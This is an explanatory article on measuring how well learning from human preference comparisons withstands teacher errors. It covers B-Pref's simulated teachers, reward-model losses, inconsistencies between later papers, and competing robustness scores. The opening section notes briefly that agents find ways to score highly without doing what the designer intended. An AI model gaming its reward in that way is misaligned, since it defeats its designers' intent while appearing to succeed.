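# Measuring how well learning from human feedback withstands teacher error

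## What is learned from human feedback, and what does a return score leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and somebody has to write the function that computes it. This is easy for a board game but hard for a robot that should clear a table or a program that should summarise a book. Agents also find ways to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written function with human judgements. A person compares two pieces of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and the agent learns from many such answers. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of comparison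 is also the common form of feedback for tuning language models.

People who give feedback make mistakes, lose concentration and disagree with one another. Researchers can measure how much these errors harm a learning algorithm, but they have mostly ranked algorithms by their results when every answer is correct.

### The learning loop

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Their system trains two neural networks in a loop. The policy picks the agent's actions, and the reward model predicts how much reward each action deserves.

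1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program cuts short clips, called segments, out of the recorded behaviour and shows them in pairs to a teacher, meaning whoever answers the questions: a person, a program or another model. In the 2017 experiments a segment lasted one to two seconds.
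3. The teacher prefers one segment, calls the two equally good, or declines to judge. A preference enters the data as (1, 0) or (0, 1) and a tied answer as (0.5, 0.5). The program discards a skipped pair.
4. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the agent carries on under the revised model.

The teacher judges less than 1% of what the agent does in these experiments, and the reward model has to generalise to the rest. The teacher also has to keep answering questions throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the answers at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. Errors can also spread, because a wrong answer distorts the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour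 supplies the next pairs of segments.

### From answers to rewards

A comparison contains no number, so the method needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over all the time steps of segment A and call the sum S_A; do the same for segment B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is then

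P(A ≻ B) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B))

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer with the label (y_A, y_B) is

loss = −( y_A · ln P(A ≻ B) + y_B · ln P(B ≻ A) )

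If S_A is 2 and S_B is 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher prefers A, 1.31 if the teacher prefers B, and 0.81 if the answer is a tie. Training changes the network's weights to lower the total loss over all stored answers, so an answer favouring B pushes S_B up and S_A down, whether or not the teacher was right.

The penalty grows with the model's confidence. When A's sum is 5 higher than B's, the model gives A a probability of 99.3%, and an answer for B adds 5.0 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues reduced this penalty by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people keep making errors even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of B cannot fall below 5%, and the same answer adds 2.9. The standard loss in later work omits this assumption. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) use the plain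 formula in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, and suggest that approximating the teacher's irrationality might improve on it.

### Scores under a perfect teacher

Human answers are slow to collect. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds per comparison, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Each curve for human feedback in that paper comes from a single run, while the curves for simulated feedback average three or five runs. A benchmark of roughly B-Pref's scale, with two algorithms, six kinds of teacher, four tasks and ten runs of each combination, requires 480 training runs. At 1,000 comparisons a run, people would need more than 500 hours to answer them. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, also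 point out that participants get to know the experiment, tire or lose interest, which spoils comparisons between algorithms.

Grading the trained agent is also difficult, because researchers cannot look up a person's reward function. They therefore take a task that already has a hand-written reward, called the ground-truth reward, and hide it from the learner. A simulated teacher uses this reward to answer the comparisons, and the researchers use it again to grade the agent. The simplest simulated teacher, the oracle teacher, always prefers the segment with the higher ground-truth reward. This method only works for tasks that have a ground-truth reward, and Metz and colleagues note that many settings may not have one, for example when the judgement is a matter of taste.

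The basic grade is the return, the total ground-truth reward that an agent collects in an episode. (Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less.) Peak return is the highest value the agent reaches at any point in training. It can differ a good deal from the return at convergence, the level at which the learning curve settles, if performance collapses late. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Lee and colleagues in the B-Pref paper divide by a reference value:

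normalised return = average return of the preference-trained agent / average return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward

An agent that collects a return of 760 where the reference agent collects 950 has a normalised return of 0.8. The value can exceed 1. With 1,400 simulated answers, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better on simulated robotics tasks than agents given the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance at intermediate steps. On robot manipulation tasks, researchers usually report the share of successful attempts instead.

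Feedback efficiency describes how much an algorithm achieves with few answers. To measure it, Lee and colleagues compare normalised returns while they vary the feedback budget, the number of comparisons the algorithm may ask for. Most of the algorithms that recur in robustness tests came out of the effort to improve this measure:

- PrefPPO is the 2017 method rebuilt on PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns only from fresh behaviour.
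- PEBBLE, from Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, lets the agent explore without any reward before the first question, so that the early segments show varied behaviour. It then reuses old experience, recomputing the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.
- SURF, from Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, adds labels that its own reward model predicts for pairs no teacher has seen, provided the model's confidence exceeds 99% (99.9% on some tasks). It also crops segments to obtain extra training examples.
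- RUNE, from Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trains several reward models and pays the agent a bonus for actions on which their predictions disagree.
- MRN, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), corrects the reward model with a second signal: how well the agent's Q-function, its estimate of future return, predicts the teacher's answers.

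Park and colleagues report a success rate near 100% on a manipulation task after a few hundred comparisons, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE with the same number. But the papers that introduced PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN used an oracle teacher for their benchmark scores. Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that human preferences would be ideal but make quick, quantitative evaluation hard.

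Nobody can infer from such a score how the algorithm behaves when the teacher makes mistakes. Every label from the oracle agrees with the reward used for grading, so an algorithm that trusts each label completely may earn the same return as one that can discount bad labels. For example, two algorithms could both reach a normalised return of 0.95 under the oracle but fall to 0.9 and 0.4 when one answer in ten is wrong, a difference that more runs with the oracle would not reveal.

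Efficiency may make teacher error more harmful. An algorithm that learns a task from 100 answers depends more on each one than an algorithm that uses 1,000, and the extra labels in SURF come from a model already influenced by any earlier mistakes. Park and colleagues set their confidence threshold because inaccurate labels of this kind can badly degrade learning. Liu and colleagues put dependence on the quality of human feedback first among MRN's limitations.

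The first experiments with people suggested that human answers can train an agent less well than an oracle's. On the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers typically ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of oracle answers, and often matched an oracle that gave 40% fewer answers. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. On one robotics task, human answers worked better than the oracle's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Each task had only one run with human answers, so the comparison cannot separate the possible causes, which Christiano and colleagues say include labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work. A simulated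 teacher with adjustable faults lets researchers vary one of these at a time.

### Earlier experiments with unreliable advisers

Researchers had tried adjustable faults before, on agents that received advice about single actions. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, trained agents on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The agents learned from the game's own score and from a simulated adviser that labelled their actions right or wrong. Policy shaping means treating such a label as evidence about which action is best, where older methods converted it into extra reward. The paper's algorithm, Advise, requires an estimate of the adviser's consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is optimal is

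C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Two net approvals give a probability of 0.94 when the adviser's C is 0.8, but only 0.60 when it is 0.55. In the second case, the agent still relies mostly on its own experience.

Griffith and colleagues varied both C and the likelihood L that the adviser comments on an action, and compared Advise with three older methods. They measured each method's gain over an unadvised agent as a share of the maximum possible reward. In Pac-Man, all four methods gained when the adviser gave perfect advice on every action, including an older method called Control Sharing, which gained 0.34. When C fell to 0.55, Control Sharing ended 2.87 below the unadvised agent, while Advise matched the unadvised agent. The ranking of the best methods also changed. Under perfect advice, Advise gained 0.77 and the older method Action Biasing gained 0.58, but with L at 0.5 and C at 0.8, Action Biasing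 gained 0.25 and Advise 0.13. Anyone who chose by the perfect-advice score would have picked the weaker algorithm for that adviser, though in Frogger Advise stayed ahead. Some of the collapse at low C may be due to tuning, since Griffith and colleagues set the older methods' parameters under perfect advice and didn't adjust them afterward, while Advise had an estimate of C.

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, compared how the frequency and consistency of advice affect a simulated robot learning to wipe a table. The adviser was another trained agent, which proposed the next action. Consistency mattered more. With advice on a quarter of the steps, the learner did about as well at a consistency of 0.8 as with no adviser, and at 0.95 it did nearly as well as with fully correct advice. At 0.75, more frequent advice slightly lowered the reward.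 Consistency had such a steep effect partly because a wrong action in this task often ends the attempt with a penalty.

The same experiments found a fault in teachers that a single consistency figure does not measure. The agent that had earned the most reward in its own training was a poor adviser, because it had nearly always used the shorter of two ways of cleaning a table and had little experience of the other. An agent that had earned less reward but had more evenly spread experience was a better adviser.

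Bignold and colleagues turned this line of work into a general methodology. The experimenter first builds a model of the user, then the agent that takes the advice, and then runs the agent against users whose characteristics vary in a controlled way. The paper lists seven characteristics and suggests a way to imitate each:

| Characteristic | What differs between people | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
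| Accuracy | How well the advice fits the situation | A fixed chance of wrong advice |
| Availability | How often the person responds | A fixed share of steps without advice |
| Concept drift | Whether person and agent still pursue the same goal | Shifting weights on several objectives |
| Reward bias | A leaning towards praise or towards criticism | A skewed chance of positive or negative feedback |
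| Cognitive bias | Preconceptions about the agent and the task | An adviser agent with partial training |
| Knowledge level | Breadth and depth of knowledge | Advice in some regions of the task only |
| Latency | The delay before advice arrives | A chance of late feedback |

Their own demonstration covers the first two. They built 36 simulated users, with accuracy and availability each ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and tested each user 100 times on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A small amount of mostly accurate advice greatly sped up learning. The sharpest loss came when accuracy dropped to 40%, the first setting at which most of the advice was wrong.

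That tipping point, and the much higher one that Cruz and colleagues found, do not apply to learning from comparisons. In all three studies the agent also received the task's own reward, so it could partly recover from bad advice through experience. An agent that learns from preferences alone has only the teacher's answers. The list of characteristics applies better. Accuracy and availability correspond to wrong and skipped answers, while latency hardly matters when the teacher judges recorded segments. Unlike a teacher who advises on single actions, one who compares segments can also call two of them equal or remember only how a segment ended, and B-Pref simulates both.

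## How is a teacher who makes mistakes simulated?

All the simulated teachers in B-Pref come from one short program, which Lee and colleagues call SimTeacher. It takes two segments, adds up the ground-truth reward in each, and returns a label. Five parameters control how far it departs from a perfect judge. One setting gives the oracle teacher, and each of the benchmark's five faulty teachers changes one of those values.

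### The SimTeacher algorithm

Let G_A and G_B be the total ground-truth reward in segments A and B. (S_A and S_B, by contrast, were the reward model's predictions.) SimTeacher works through four steps:

1. Skip test: if both G_A and G_B are below a threshold δ_skip, the teacher declines to judge and the program discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
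2. Tie test: if G_A and G_B differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, the label is (0.5, 0.5).
3. Sampled preference: otherwise, the program draws a preference at random, and the segment with more reward has the better chance.
4. Random flip: with probability ε, the program reverses the preference it has just drawn, as if a person had pressed the wrong key.

The draw in the third step follows the Bradley-Terry model, with two additions:

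P(A ≻ B) = exp(β · D_A) / (exp(β · D_A) + exp(β · D_B))

D_A = r_H + γ · r_(H−1) + γ² · r_(H−2) + … + γ^(H−1) · r_1

Here H is the number of steps in a segment and r_t is the ground-truth reward at step t. A discount factor γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving less weight to earlier steps, whereas training algorithms give less weight to later ones. At γ = 1 every step counts equally and D_A is the same as G_A. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the larger sum. At β = 0 the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity it always picks the one with the larger sum. In the code that Lee and colleagues released, a β of −1 stands for infinity.

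The order of the steps has few consequences. Two poor segments with nearly equal rewards lead to a skip and not a tie, because the skip test comes first. It makes no difference whether the program applies flips before or after ties, since (0.5, 0.5) reversed is still (0.5, 0.5). If the draw and the flip can both go wrong, a flip sometimes repairs a bad draw. When the draw is wrong with probability p, the final answer is wrong with probability

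p · (1 − ε) + (1 − p) · ε

With p at 0.27 and ε at 0.1, this comes to 0.32, and not to the 0.37 that adding the two would suggest.

Skipping questions also reduces the number of answers the reward model learns from. In the training procedure published by Lee and colleagues, each feedback session has a fixed number of questions, and skipped questions count toward it. If the teacher skips 100 of 1,000 questions, the reward model learns from 900 answers. A low score with such a teacher may therefore reflect the smaller number of answers as well as which pairs the teacher judged. An experimenter who replaced every skipped question with a new one would measure only the effect of which pairs were judged.

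### The six teachers

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None: β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always prefers the segment with more reward |
| Stoc (stochastic) | β = 1 | Wrong at random, more often when the segments are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Wrong one time in ten, whatever the pair |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | No answer when both segments earn little |
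| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | A tie when the segments earn nearly the same |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Wrong when the end of the segments points the other way |

The appendix of the B-Pref paper lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the oracle. This is a misprint, since the main text and the settings published with the code both give 0.1. The code's documentation calls the Stoc teacher "Noisy", and some later papers use that name too.

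Skip and Equal withhold information but never reverse a preference, and in B-Pref's experiments they did much less harm than the wrong answers of Mistake and Stoc. The other three teachers contradict the ground-truth reward in different ways. Mistake is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. Its error rate is an average, so a run with 100 comparisons usually has between 4 and 16 wrong answers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises this teacher by replacing the constant error rate ε with a function of the two segments.

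Repeating a question reduces errors for some of these teachers but not all. If the Mistake teacher judges the same pair three times and the majority decides, its error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%. The same procedure lowers a Stoc teacher's error rate on a pair from 27% to 18%. The Myopic teacher gives the same answer every time, so repetition can't correct its errors.

### How the Skip and Equal thresholds move

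A fixed threshold for skips or ties would not work across the benchmark's tasks. B-Pref has two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, and a difference of 3 points may be large in one task and trivial in another. Lee and colleagues therefore tie both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

δ = (H / T) × R × 0.1

T is the number of steps in an episode and R is the average return of the current policy. A segment of H steps has a total reward of (H / T) × R on average, and the threshold is a tenth of that. With segments of 50 steps, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average return of 600, that average is 30 and the threshold is 3.

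The threshold rises as the agent improves, from 0.5 at an average return of 100 to 4.5 at 900. The Equal teacher therefore states a preference between segments that earn 20 and 22 while the average return is below 400, but calls the same pair a tie once the return is higher. The Skip teacher becomes stricter in the same way. This plausibly models a person whose standards rise with the agent's skill, but it also means that faster and slower learners face different teachers at the same point in training.

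In the settings published with the code, the Mistake, Skip and Equal teachers each have one parameter set to 0.1. Only the Mistake teacher's value is a probability, so the 0.1 in this formula is not a rate, despite the parameters' similar names. The Skip teacher declines to judge when both segments earn less than a tenth of the current average, so how often it skips depends on what the agent has been doing. An agent that walks steadily produces almost no such pairs, although clumsy segments from early in training may still turn up in its stored experience. The number of ties also depends on the agent's behavior, since two segments from a skilled and consistent agent will often earn nearly the same.

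The rules also assume that rewards aren't negative. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses preferences to correct a rough hand-written reward for training robots, includes a reaching task whose true reward is minus the distance between the gripper and an object. Every segment in that task has a negative total, so a program that followed the printed algorithm literally, with δ_skip at 0, would skip every pair even for the oracle teacher. The adaptive threshold fails too, because a negative average return makes δ_equal negative. No difference can be smaller than that, so the Equal teacher never reports a tie. The Skip teacher would discard pairs of average quality and judge only those in which at least one segment's loss is less than a tenth of the average. To use SimTeacher on such a task, the experimenter has to switch off the skip test or shift the rewards to make them positive.

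### A short-sighted judgement, worked through

Meta-world segments in B-Pref last 25 steps. Suppose segment A earns a reward of 1 in each of its first 14 steps and nothing afterward, while segment B earns nothing until its last 11 steps and then 1 in each. The oracle teacher prefers A because its total reward is 14 and B's is 11.

With γ = 0.9, the last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on back to the first step, which has a weight of 0.08. The sums become

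D_A = 0.9¹¹ + 0.9¹² + … + 0.9²⁴ ≈ 2.4

D_B = 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

The Myopic teacher prefers B, and it does so every time because its β is infinite. If the reward stands for staying upright, A shows a robot that walks and then falls, and B shows one that gets up late and keeps walking. Many people might reasonably prefer B too, because its robot is on its feet when the segment ends. Preferring B counts as an error because the ground-truth sum covers only what happens within the segment.

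The same γ has a stronger effect on longer segments. With a γ of 0.9, the first half of a 50-step segment in the walking tasks carries less than 7% of the total weight, so the teacher mostly judges the last 25 steps. In a 25-step segment, the first 12 steps still carry about 20%. Strong discounting doesn't produce errors by itself, though. If one robot earns more than the other at every step, the Myopic teacher and the oracle agree. Wrong answers appear only when the robot that earns more changes partway through, which happens more often with erratic agents than with steady ones. A given γ therefore doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

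### Why the Stoc teacher depends on the scale of the reward

For the Stoc teacher, the probability of a wrong answer depends only on the gap between G_A and G_B:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap))

The Stoc teacher gives the wrong answer 27% of the time when the rewards in a pair differ by 1 point, 5% when they differ by 3, and less than 1% when they differ by 5. But the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. If a designer multiplies every reward in a task by ten, the best behaviour and the oracle's answers stay the same, but a pair that was 1 point apart is now 10 points apart, and the Stoc teacher's error rate on it falls from 27% to about one in 22,000.

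In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues set β to 1 on every task, although they note that each environment has its own reward scale and introduced the adaptive thresholds for that reason. If performance drops less under Stoc on one task than on another, the first task may be easier to learn from noisy answers, or its rewards may only be larger. Dividing β by the reward of an average segment, similar to how the thresholds already adjust for scale, would remove most of this ambiguity.

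A teacher described in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) shows how much the scale can matter. The paper groups simulated users by their tastes and adapts B-Pref's teachers to a different kind of feedback, in which a user labels a single segment as good or bad. Each segment gets a score between 0 and 1, and an error-free user calls it good if the score is above 0.5. The stochastic version replaces this rule with a probability:

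P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (score − 0.5)))

At the milder of the paper's two noise levels, β is 1, as in B-Pref. The score is never more than 0.5 from the cutoff, so the teacher has at least a 38% chance of mislabeling any segment, even a perfect one. With the same β, a B-Pref teacher comparing segments 5 points apart is almost never wrong.

The error rate also depends on the learner. Many algorithms choose the pairs on which their reward model is least certain, and Lee and colleagues found that the Equal teacher marks these pairs as ties more often than randomly chosen pairs. Uncertain pairs thus tend to be close pairs, on which the Stoc teacher makes most of its errors. Two algorithms trained with the same β may therefore receive different shares of wrong answers. If experimenters reported the share for each algorithm, readers could tell whether an algorithm handles errors badly or receives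 more of them.

With β = 1 and γ = 1, Stoc follows the same formula that the standard loss uses to fit the reward model, so it is the only faulty teacher whose behaviour matches the learner's assumptions. A gap of 1 produces answers in a ratio of 73 to 27 and a gap of 2 a ratio of 88 to 12, so with enough answers the reward model could learn from Stoc's errors how large the gaps are, which it cannot learn from the oracle's answers. The Mistake teacher produces a ratio of 90 to 10 for every pair, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 in the same formula, whether the true gap is 0.5 or 50. In practice the match with Stoc is also imperfect, because B-Pref limits the reward model's output to values between −1 and 1 per step and some tasks give larger rewards.

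### One name, several teachers

Later papers often state that they use the B-Pref teachers but define them differently. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Skip teacher that discards a random 10% of the pairs, so the learner gets fewer answers but the remaining pairs are still a fair sample of the original ones. B-Pref's Skip teacher removes pairs in which both segments are poor. These are most common at the start of training, when the learner has the least information. An algorithm could easily perform well with one of these teachers and poorly with the other.

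Metcalf and colleagues also word the tie rule differently, describing a tie as a difference of less than 0.5% of the average return. If that means the return of a whole episode, B-Pref's rule gives the same threshold in the standard case of a 50-step segment in a 1,000-step episode (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005). With other segment or episode lengths, the two rules would diverge. The experiments ran on B-Pref's published implementation, so the random skips may exist only in the description, but readers who rebuild the teacher from the text would still get a different one.

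The B-Pref paper describes Skip inconsistently. Its algorithm and definition discard pairs in which both segments earn little reward, but its discussion of the results says Skip passes over pairs with similar behaviour, which is closer to the rule for ties. *RIME* (2024), which proposes an algorithm for learning from noisy preferences, keeps the low-reward version in its appendix. It writes the tie threshold as δ, which a reader could take for a constant.

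*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* replaces B-Pref's skipping rule, which depends on the reward, with random removal of labels. The paper explains that it does this because its users label one segment at a time from data recorded in advance. It removes 10% of labels at the milder noise level and 25% at the stronger one. It also changes the tie rule, so that a segment gets the label 0.5 if its score lies within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff at the milder level, or within 0.2 at the stronger one.

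Software defaults can cause the same confusion. The *preference comparisons* module of imitation, an open-source library for learning rewards from people, has a simulated teacher with a temperature parameter that plays the role of 1/β. The default is 1, so a researcher who doesn't change it trains with a Stoc teacher, not an oracle. The teacher has no parameters for skips or random flips. It has an option to return the probability itself as the label, for example 0.73 instead of a sampled 1 or 0, which gives the learner far more information than any single human answer could.

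Implementations differ even in how the oracle treats two segments that earn exactly the same reward. B-Pref's written definition has the oracle prefer the first segment only if it earned more, so the second wins every tie. The oracle that Metcalf and colleagues describe marks tied segments as equal, as does the imitation library at a temperature of 0. Ties are rare in B-Pref's own tasks, which give some reward at nearly every step. They would be common in a task that gives reward only on success, because most early segments earn nothing. In such a task, B-Pref's supposedly perfect teacher would prefer one failure over another only because it came second.

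### One flaw at a time

Lee and colleagues change one parameter at a time to isolate its effect. If the task, budget and everything else stay the same, and an algorithm does well with the oracle but badly with the Mistake teacher, the random flips are the cause.

This inference fails if anything besides the teacher changes too. *Residual Reward Models* reports that, on a button-pressing task, existing algorithms had a success rate of 72% with a stochastic teacher and 16% with one that randomly flipped 10% of its answers. The figures can't show how much of this gap is due to the teacher, because the stochastic test used PEBBLE and ran for 300,000 steps, while the tests with flipped answers used MRN and ran for 500,000. Comparing the tests with flipped answers to each other is sounder. When the share of flipped answers rose from 10% to 15%, MRN's success rate fell from 16% to 2%.

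The effects of a teacher's flaws don't simply add up, so testing each flaw separately doesn't show what they do together. If segment A earns 0.1 more than segment B at each of 50 steps, the total gap is 5. The Myopic teacher always gets this pair right, because A is ahead throughout, and the Stoc teacher gets it wrong 0.7% of the time. For a teacher with both flaws, discounting shrinks the gap to about 1, and the error rate rises to 27%. A person who mainly remembers the end of a clip and is unsure about close calls has both flaws.

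Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single flaw exactly models a person, and point out that their program can combine several. Combining flaws can produce odd behavior, though, because the skip and tie tests use undiscounted totals. A teacher that is both myopic and inclined to call ties counts the whole segment equally when it checks for a tie, but mostly the end when it states a preference. In the example with totals of 14 and 11, a tie threshold of 4 would make this teacher call the two segments equal, even though its discounted sums, 2.4 and 6.9, differ by more than 4.

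*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* mixes the flaws by applying one of the five types, picked at random, to each label. This changes 16% of the labels at the milder setting and 28% at the stronger one. The mixture is broader than any single teacher, but the results don't show which flaw does the damage. At the milder setting, the near-random stochastic type must account for at least 7.5 of the 16 percentage points. The simulated users can also be short-sighted about one segment and careless about the next, whereas a person's short-sightedness would presumably last for the whole session and affect many answers in the same direction.

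The five parameters can't simulate every kind of human error. SimTeacher calculates every answer from the same reward that is later used to evaluate the agent, so its teachers differ only in how well they judge behavior by that reward. It doesn't simulate fatigue or personal preferences.

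## How are the results turned into a robustness score?

B-Pref has no single robustness score. For each task, Lee and colleagues plot one normalised return per algorithm and teacher, 48 values in all. To compare how well the algorithms cope with errors, readers have to summarise these values themselves, and the way they do so can change the ranking.

### What B-Pref reports

Each value summarises ten training runs that differ only in their random numbers. The main figure is the interquartile mean, or IQM. To calculate it, sort the runs by score, drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. An appendix adds the mean, the median and the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, usually a normalised return of 1:

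optimality gap = average over all runs of max(0, 1 − normalised return)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the IQM and the optimality gap for experiments with only a handful of runs. The IQM is a compromise between the mean, which a few extreme scores can dominate, and the median, which needs many more runs to give a stable estimate.

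A drawback of using the IQM to test robustness is that it can leave out the runs that collapse, and occasional collapse may be exactly the damage that wrong answers do. Suppose that eight of ten runs with a fallible teacher reach a normalised return of 0.9 and two collapse to 0.1. The IQM and the median are both 0.9, while the mean is 0.74 and the optimality gap is 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest averaging the worst 25% of runs, to track progress on the hardest tasks. In this example the two worst runs average 0.1, so reporting that figure alongside the IQM would reveal the collapses.

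The 95% intervals in B-Pref come from the bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result would vary if somebody repeated the experiment:

1. Draw ten runs at random from the ten available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of the new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results.
4. Take the values 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the list as the ends of the interval.

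When an experiment covers several tasks, the stratified bootstrap draws runs separately within each task. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap confidence intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. They found that 5 to 10 runs per game were enough for a score pooled over all the games, but the interval for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to contain the true value about 95% of the time. B-Pref's intervals cover ten runs on one task, so they are probably too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as a default but advises looking at the distribution of scores first, because Student's t interval gives tighter bounds from few runs when its assumptions hold.

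### Six ways to condense the returns

Let R_O be an algorithm's average return under the oracle teacher, R_k its average return under fallible teacher k, and R(ε) its average return when a share ε of the answers is flipped.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | R_O − R_k | Return lost, in the task's own units |
| Retention | R_k / R_O | Share of the oracle return that remains |
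| Mean over teachers | (R_1 + … + R_K) / K | Typical return across K teachers |
| Worst teacher | min(R_1, …, R_K) | Lowest return across K teachers |
| Area under the curve | Area under R(ε) from ε = a to ε = b, divided by b − a | Average return over a range of error rates |
| Threshold error rate | Smallest ε at which R(ε) < f · R(ε₀) | Errors the algorithm can take before it falls below a fraction f of a reference return |

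Normalising the returns divides R_k and R_O by the same number, so it leaves retention unchanged. It does change the absolute drop, so drops are comparable between tasks only after normalisation.

Some of these scores have precedents. *RIME*, whose algorithm of the same name discards or reverses answers that clash with its reward model's predictions, prints a mean over four teachers. One of the four is the oracle, so good results with a perfect teacher can offset poor results with fallible ones. The same paper averages returns over five error rates, which comes close to an area under the curve. It also states that the algorithm fails on the Walker task at an error rate of 45%, which is a threshold, but without defining failure. (The return there was 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%.)

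Retention has the longest history. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, discuss the relative loss of accuracy of a classifier trained on noisy data. If A_0 is its accuracy in percent without noise and A_x its accuracy with x% noise, the loss is

(A_0 − A_x) / A_0

This is 1 minus retention. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (2017) explains the weakness of the measure: a classifier whose accuracy doesn't fall at all gets a perfect score of 0 even if it was poor from the start, and so ranks above a much better classifier that loses a little. Sáez and colleagues proposed the equalized loss of accuracy as a correction:

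(100 − A_x) / A_0

Its numerator is the error that remains under noise, so a classifier has to be accurate to score well.

Image recognition has a similar pair of measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested classifiers on photographs degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. Their corruption error is a classifier's total error over the five levels, divided by that of AlexNet, an older network. The division adjusts for the fact that fog is harder to cope with than a change in brightness. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

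relative corruption error = (rise in the classifier's error) / (rise in AlexNet's error)

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes corruption error and relative corruption error as basic metrics of the field, but they can rank networks differently. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the newer network ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 76.7% and a relative corruption error of 105%. It misclassified fewer corrupted images than AlexNet, but corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on clean images explained most of the apparent progress in robustness.

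The returns in B-Pref have the same ambiguity. One algorithm may do better than another with a fallible teacher because errors harm it less, or because it does better with any teacher.

### One task, three winners

*RIME* compares PEBBLE, MRN and RIME under the Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers, with five runs of each combination. The paper gives average returns and standard deviations but no drops or retention values, so those are new arithmetic on its published averages. On Hammer, a task in which a robot arm drives a screw into a wall, the success rates in percent lead to these scores:

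| | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 37.5 | 67.2 | 56.0 |
| Myopic | 48.4 | 41.6 | 70.6 |
| Absolute drop, Oracle to Myopic | −10.9 | 25.6 | −14.6 |
| Retention, Oracle to Myopic | 1.29 | 0.62 | 1.26 |
| Mean of Equal, Skip and Myopic | 52.3 | 46.0 | 59.7 |
| Worst of Equal, Skip and Myopic | 48.4 | 41.6 | 53.8 |

MRN has the best result under the oracle, PEBBLE has the highest retention, and RIME leads on everything else. PEBBLE and RIME rank in opposite orders on absolute drop and retention, although both scores use the same two returns. RIME gained more percentage points, but PEBBLE gained more in proportion because it started lower. Counting the oracle also changes the order of MRN and PEBBLE. MRN is ahead by 51.3 to 48.6 in the paper's mean over four teachers, but PEBBLE is ahead by 52.3 to 46.0 without the oracle.

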